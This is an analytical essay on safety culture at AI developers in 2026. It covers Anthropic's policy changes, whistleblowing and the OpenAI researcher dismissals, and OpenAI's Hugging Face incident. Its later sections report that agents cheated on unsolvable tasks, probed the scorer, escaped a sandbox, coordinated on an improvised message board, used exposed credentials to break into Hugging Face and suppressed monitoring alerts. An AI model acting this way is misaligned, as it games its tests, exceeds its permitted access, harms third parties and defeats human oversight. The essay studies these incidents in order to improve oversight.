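Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of their early recruits came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre, and that it had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

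EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median Anthropic employee has been at the company for about nine months. This is a rough figure from an outsider. If it is right and few people have left, the workforce has about doubled in nine months, and half the current employees never worked there when it was smaller.

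Anthropic has tried to counter the dilution. Amodei says he spends up to 40 per cent of his time on culture (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*). Interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless (The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeats this from earlier reports). Candidates can learn the company's priorities from the question, but it is a poor test of their own priorities because the right answer is obvious.

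On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record, and its employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, though holdings must vary enormously. A safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the average employee over $4 million on paper.

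Anthropic's legal structure is meant to resist this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a social mission, and an independent trust can appoint four of the seven directors. But the trust can be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. Another law professor, Stavros Gadinis, noted that the founders and the trust had agreed to delay releasing a powerful model, Mythos, but did so when they felt they were ahead. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure.

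WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, when Amodei announced that training of the next model would start at least six weeks late. Investors evidently did not panic. But the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and investors may have been reacting to other news, so a single day is weak evidence of how they would treat a delay that lost the company its lead.

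Two former employees have made more serious criticisms. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026)). Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that made models more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

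Zarkesh attributes this change to the founding belief itself, not to greedy newcomers. He believes that Anthropic still selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. In his account, staff who think their company is the one most likely to do good come to see keeping it ahead as a moral duty, which makes compromising on safety easier to justify. He also found that clever, well-meaning colleagues who shared his biases made those biases harder to notice. If he is right, screening recruits for commitment will not help much, because committed people are the most exposed to this reasoning.

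People who resign are more likely than others to be unhappy with a company, and Zarkesh worked in only part of it. His letter is more persuasive because it credits Anthropic with making sacrifices, including the training delay and the transfer of many researchers to safety work.

### The changed pause pledge

Critics most often cite a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

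Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its safety policy. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the safeguards the old policy pointed towards, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers, were beyond what any one company could achieve. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

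Anthropic's old pledge was less absolute than most people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that had always let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor's actions. In the first version this applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version extended it to any rival about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had not corrected the impression that its promise was binding, and some people lost trust in the company when it dropped the promise.

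Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. NASA's engineers faced a similar temptation when they classed foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The new policy keeps existing safeguards, publishes a report on overall risk every three to six months, and sets public goals that the company grades itself on. Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

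In the normalisation of deviance at NASA, the agency kept its rules but waived them flight by flight, which concealed the standard it actually followed. Anthropic changed its rule openly, explained why, and let outsiders argue about it. But both organisations relaxed a limit as they approached it, and each relaxation makes the next one easier to defend. Anthropic's staff could guard against this by comparing each new version with the 2023 policy as well as with the previous version.

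### Whether competition punishes a careful company

An invented example shows why a company might hesitate to slow down alone. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The table gives one company's profit and the chance of a disaster that would hurt both.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | $50 billion, 2% risk | $20 billion, 6% risk |
| **Company is fast** | $80 billion, 6% risk | $50 billion, 10% risk |

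Whatever its rival does, a company that goes fast earns $30 billion more and adds four percentage points to the risk of a disaster. Speed therefore pays unless a disaster would cost the company more than $750 billion ($30 billion divided by 0.04). If both companies reason this way, both go fast and earn the same profit as if both had been careful, but with five times the risk.

Whether executives find care worthwhile depends heavily on how much risk they believe speed adds. If they think it adds only one percentage point, a disaster would have to cost them $3 trillion to justify care. They also have little financial reason to count harm to anyone else. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested early in 2026 that no company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's Amodei calls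 his six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*), and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

Amodei replies that a careful company can change the payoffs, an idea he calls the Race to the Top. Rivals can copy its safety methods once it publishes them, and good practices attract recruits and customers, so other companies have to match them. In the example, if a reputation for care wins a company $20 billion of business from a faster rival, the reward for speed falls from $30 billion to $10 billion. A disaster costing $250 billion is then enough to make care the better choice. He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

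Some evidence supports his view. Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example and several laws that drew on such frameworks. Governments were also pressing developers for written safety policies at the time, so Anthropic was not the only influence. Imitation can also lower standards. In early 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reported a retreat from pause promises in July, which is consistent with that worry.

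Zarkesh objects that a company cannot lead rivals that distrust it, writing that after alienating people "it is difficult to lead them by example" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026). Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier partly by saying that others would be worse, so it has a motive to think badly of them. Taking a more charitable view of OpenAI would make its own speed harder to defend. Zarkesh sees OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores as a conciliatory gesture, but admits that a limit based on those scores might suit OpenAI.

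His objection is stronger for some practices than for others. A company can copy a rival's framework or hire outside evaluators without trusting the rival, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators while competing fiercely with it. But holding back a model is safe for a company's business only if its competitors hold back too. Shared thresholds and outside evaluators could replace some of the missing trust with evidence. Zarkesh expects that some cases would still be ambiguous, and that each company would have to trust its rivals to keep to the spirit of the agreement.

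## Whether employees can raise concerns

Zarkesh and Coxon published their criticisms of AI companies after leaving them. A safety culture needs employees to raise concerns earlier, while they still work at the company and the problem is small. Whether they do depends on how the company treats mistakes, how colleagues react to awkward questions, and what the law lets an employer do to someone who reports a danger.

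### Just culture, psychological safety and legal protection

In a just culture, people are not punished for honest mistakes or for making reports, but they are punished for reckless acts. European aviation has had a legal definition of the term since *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). The definition protects front-line staff from punishment for acts and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

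Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, defined psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, she found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from their mistakes, for example by discussing errors and asking for help. An earlier study of eight hospital units had found that those with better leadership recorded more medication errors, and she concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report them. A company that opens a reporting channel should therefore not treat a rise in reports as bad news.

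Whistleblower law lets employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing challenge their employer in court if it retaliates. It usually helps them only after the retaliation has harmed them, and only if they reported a problem the law covers to a person or body it specifies.

An engineer needs psychological safety to say in a meeting that a colleague's safety test looks too easy, because the law won't help her if the team laughs at her. She needs a just culture to admit that she accidentally connected a test system to the internet. If she takes evidence of falsified results to a regulator, she needs legal protection.

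An employee may also feel able to speak up without knowing what the consequences will be. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company for serving subpoenas on groups that had campaigned against it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he began, "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

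### Errors, risky habits and reckless acts

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who adapted just culture for hospitals, distinguishes three kinds of behaviour by what the person intended and knew. The invented examples below all end with an AI agent reaching the live internet during a test.

| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An engineer mistypes a network setting | Support the engineer and make the mistake harder to repeat |
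| Risky habit | The team leaves a connection open between tests because closing it takes twenty minutes | Coach the team and make the safe method quicker |
| Reckless act | An engineer knows the agent is trying to escape but opens the connection to meet a deadline | Discipline the engineer |

Whether managers punish a mistake should not depend on how much damage it caused. If they punish a typing mistake only when it leads an AI agent to cause harm, they are punishing bad luck. Engineers will then learn to hide mistakes that turn out harmless, which are the near misses a company most needs to hear about.

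To tell these cases apart, James Reason recommended a substitution test, which is to consider whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing one person will do little good. But the test can excuse too much where departing from the rules has become normal. At NASA, for example, other managers would have waived the same O-ring rule. So managers need to correct a risky habit even when they do not punish anyone for it.

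Someone has to decide which conduct loses protection. European law, as reproduced in imibo's *European Union Regulations*, removes it for wilful misconduct and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that amounts to a profound professional failure. The *European Just Culture Declaration* from ATCEUC, a federation of air traffic controllers' unions, adds that each organisation's rules should set out the process for judging unacceptable behaviour and name the people involved. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it found that people were submitting more reports, but that organisations such as airlines and airports had trouble putting the just culture provisions into practice, even with a legal definition.

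### How fear hides a hazard

Suppose a company has 20 near misses in a year, and staff report each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that managers receive at least one report is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. Managers may dismiss a single report as a fluke, so the table also gives the chance of at least two.

| Chance of reporting each near miss | Expected number of reports | At least one report | At least two reports |
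|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 33% | 6% |
| 20% | 4 | 99% | 93% |

A company does not need every employee to be brave enough to raise concerns, because managers will almost certainly learn that something is wrong even if staff report only one near miss in five.

Assuming that reports are independent is optimistic, because people in a team share a manager and talk to one another. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that the whole team is frightened and reports nothing, and that otherwise it has a 40 per cent chance of reporting each near miss. The average reporting rate is still 20 per cent, but the chance that managers receive any report falls from 99 to about 50 per cent.

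A second reporting channel helps if fear of the team's manager does not deter staff from using it. If an anonymous line to another department picked up 5 per cent of near misses, whatever the team's mood, the chance of at least one report would rise from 50 to about 82 per cent. The line would lose this advantage if staff suspected that the company could trace their messages.

Managers can also receive a warning and do nothing about it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman from 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The warning came months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that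 testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI, and all three had pressed the company to preserve monitorability, meaning people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes down. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

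On 1 September 2026, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account carried by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, of passing on the information. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him on the app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

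News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, and the company replied the next day.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information", not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the company's reply, which referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for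 the dismissals.

The three researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them when they left. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. In his post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal on monitorability, but said he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first.

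Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for earlier work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies having leaked any. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, who received it or which policy each person broke. The House Democrats asked for these details by 13 November, and asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

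The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though all three were dismissed at the same time. Wiblin also campaigns for staff to put more pressure on AI companies, so he is already sympathetic to the researchers. A single leak investigation that led to all three people would explain the timing just as well. The researchers may also have broken a rule that OpenAI would have forgiven a less troublesome employee for breaking. One way to find out would be to compare their treatment with that of colleagues who broke the same rules but had not criticised the company.

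### What a just culture would have required

The missing facts determine which kind of behaviour was involved. If Wang's account is complete, opening the email was an honest error that the company had made more likely by leaving her access in place. Using disappearing messages on an unapproved app looks like a risky habit, particularly if Korbak is right that people throughout Silicon Valley consider it good security practice. Deliberately giving an outsider the design of a model would be a wilful violation, which no just culture would protect.

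OpenAI had a legitimate need for secrecy. Its model designs are valuable to competitors, and some secrets also matter for safety. Pachocki called *The Information*'s report confused but worried publicly about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A detailed leak of how to build such a model could have encouraged that race.

A fair procedure can accommodate this. Before any dispute, the company would tell staff which subjects they could discuss with outside assessors, and how. Anthropic, for example, has told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. If the company suspected a breach, it would give each employee involved a confidential written allegation and a chance to answer it. Somebody outside the employee's chain of command, such as a board committee or an independent lawyer, would then decide whether the act was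 an error, a habit or a deliberate breach. The company could tell the rest of its staff what kind of conduct had broken the rules, without revealing the secret.

OpenAI says its investigation was thorough and it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so the lack of a written explanation does not show that OpenAI broke the law. Privacy also protects employees, but it is a weaker reason for withholding an explanation from the people concerned. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns.

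The researchers would have had duties too. Staff who deal with outside assessors should use company-approved channels, get written permission to discuss sensitive subjects, and keep a record of what they share. Disappearing messages protect a conversation from hackers, but they destroy evidence that could show an employee did nothing wrong. If the approved channels made honest work with METR impractical, then in a just culture the researchers would have had to report that problem and OpenAI would have had to fix it.

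The dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because psychological safety depends on what colleagues believe. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is in dispute with the company, and no published survey shows how common this fear is. But if employees can't tell which rule their colleagues broke, they don't know how to avoid breaking it themselves, and their safest course is to say less to everyone.

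In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections.

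### Letters, resignations and pressure from inside

In 2024, contracts were the main obstacle to raising concerns. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign a lifelong one. Sayidali and colleagues report that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares, which made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

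That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to punish people who disclosed risks publicly after other channels had failed (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). About half of the signatories withheld their names. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed by name, credited the company with changing its agreements but said employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages" (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*).

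Two years later, far more people were willing to sign. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies backed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Signing as a large group gives employees some protection, since a company cannot easily fire hundreds of researchers for the same opinion. But signing a general appeal is also safer than reporting a specific fault in an employer's next model.

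Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted more political attention. One reason he gave for leaving was that people who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. The following week, senators were negotiating a bill that would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm, according to the Reuters story *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026). Amodei and Altman also endorsed pacing that month. It is hard to separate the effect of Coxon's resignation from that of the Hugging Face attack, because METR had published its findings on the attack shortly before he resigned, and he told the *Journal* that they had shaken him.

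Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic, which suggests at least some employees there felt able to disagree openly. Researchers have also changed company policy without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees take some of the credit for moving the company from resisting regulation towards supporting it. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

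These researchers have influence because few people can do their work and rival companies would gladly hire them. Executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash, so staff pressure was probably only one reason for the changes. Contractors who label data or run tests may see a fault first, but they have less influence because they don't have offers worth millions from rival companies or large audiences online.

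### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has protected some employees of frontier developers who raise concerns. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules. The law also bans contracts that prevent such reports, according to the text on FindLaw.

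Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must send the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with directors and officers at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. Employers must also give staff written notice of their rights every year (Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025)). An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. This should help when the company and the employee give different explanations for a dismissal.

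The law's main weakness is its high threshold for danger. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer's concern that a model will help hackers do $200 million of damage does not meet that threshold. The engineer may still be protected if the company has departed from its own published safety framework, because the law requires large developers to follow theirs, but a vague framework gives employees less to report.

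The law also leaves out many people who might notice a danger. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI, describes this group as poorly defined. Outside evaluators get no protection. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

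METR, Greenblatt and journalists are not on the list of people to whom an employee may report. The OpenAI researchers' conversations with outside groups would therefore not qualify by themselves. Their warnings to executives might qualify if the researchers had reasonable cause to think that less readable models created a catastrophic risk.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019) covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. People can go to the authorities without trying the internal channel first. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the Directive's protection to people who report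 breaches of the Act.

The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it lists, so someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may not be protected. This gap is smaller for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and failing to do so is a breach. A larger difficulty is that most frontier developers have their headquarters and many of their researchers in the United States, where a dismissed employee would normally rely on American law.

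The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close some of the American gaps. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without applying California's thresholds for deaths and damage. It would also cover contractors and former employees, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, days before news of the OpenAI dismissals broke, but it was still pending in early November.

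## How developers learn from incidents

A warning from an employee or a monitoring system is of little use unless the company learns from it. Learning from an incident takes four steps:

1. Detect the problem, if possible while it is still small.
2. Disclose it to the people it affects and to other companies that could make the same mistake.
3. Find the organisational causes, such as deadlines, missing checks or unclear authority.
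4. Change how people work, and check that the change helps.

Many organisations respond to an incident only by repairing the fault. A learning organisation also routinely changes the conditions that allowed it. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment because an engineer chose the wrong setting. The developer could correct the setting, then ask why nobody checks settings before a test and make a check compulsory. The management theorist Chris Argyris called the repair single-loop learning and the wider change double-loop learning.

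### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, without some of its usual safeguards, to measure their full ability. Each agent had to break into a practice target, but many looked for ways to cheat instead. They escaped from the sandbox, found login details that people had left exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they took internal passwords, a limited amount of data and four private collections of code. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release.

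METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed how the attack spread. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. One agent handed out tasks to many of the others. About 700 joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it went beyond their assignments. At least one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, according to an excerpt in the copy of the report on the LessWrong forum.

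Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues at METR think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate correct answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. If METR's account is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

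### Warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

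On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the cyber test. Responders traced the activity to agents that were using the message board and trying to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The test continued for another week, until the agents' activity knocked the internal service offline.

Responders then discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They replaced the service, withdrew a login that all the agents shared, blocked the flaws the agents had used, and told the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents found another way onto the internet within about a day. The company had repaired the fault, but it was still giving persistent agents tasks they could not solve honestly.

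Information also failed to reach the leaders responsible for incident response. The staff who answered the alarm of 27 June identified the message board, but according to OpenAI's report, those leaders did not know in early July that it existed or how much it mattered.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July it disclosed a break-in by an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, this time because agents were attacking its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. The two companies compared evidence on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly named its models the next day.

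### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. But the report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June.

There are several possible reasons. Models cheat on tests so often that staff may have stopped finding it alarming, which would be normalisation of deviance. Staff may also have lacked the authority to stop a test that other teams were waiting for, or felt the pressure for speed that House Democrats described in their letter to Sam Altman. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that no monitor was watching the model because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after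 the Hugging Face breach*). An investigator would need to interview the staff and read their messages to decide between these explanations.

Wijk and colleagues at METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their remit excluded the company's earlier incidents, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they wrote that the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

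They also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had tried not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh these concerns. A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while setting such restrictive terms, and asked for the access that American transport accident investigators have. METR has also called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

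METR's report is therefore good evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it does not explain why people at OpenAI did not stop them.

### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested these allegations.

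The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear from that number how serious the incidents were, since some may have been break-ins and others brief visits to a forbidden web page. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

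OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

Pusateri's reply has some support. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also revealed that their models got into real organisations during tests. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so if Anthropic had the same kind of incident, a culture peculiar to OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation. But other companies' incidents do not excuse OpenAI's decision to let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June.

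Bonta's claim about culture will be harder to prove than the missed warnings, because one accident cannot establish it. A common cause would be much more plausible if many of the 80 incidents came from different teams and staff had dismissed early warnings in most of them. The details Bonta says OpenAI is withholding could therefore help either side.

### How long incidents took to surface

The table lists incidents that developers disclosed in 2026. "Unclear" means the cited accounts give no date or do not identify who noticed the problem.

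| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Who noticed it first | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents set up a message board and reached the internet during training | May | About 26 May | An internal team | August |
| OpenAI: agents took over an internal service | 26 June to 4 July | Alarm on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring | August |
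| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 21 July |
| OpenAI: agents took over parts of its research infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring | August |
| OpenAI: unauthorised activity on a wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After press reports |
| OpenAI: unauthorised activity on Australian government websites (the Medicare case) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably September |
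| OpenAI: model in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | About 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | By 25 September |
| OpenAI: agents in internal use suppressed monitoring alerts | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI | Early October |
| Anthropic: models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Unclear | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Meta: model got into real organisations during tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

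The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google is not in the table because eWeek names only Anthropic and Meta as rivals that revealed such incidents.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident within a day of making the connection, when the victim had already gone public. It waited until August to disclose what its staff had seen in May, which had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. Those priorities are understandable, but near misses let other companies learn with the least harm. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI's news prompted Anthropic to look, an earlier warning might have led it to find the problem sooner. Anthropic's models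 had been breaking into organisations since April, so its monitoring seems to have missed the break-ins for weeks or months.

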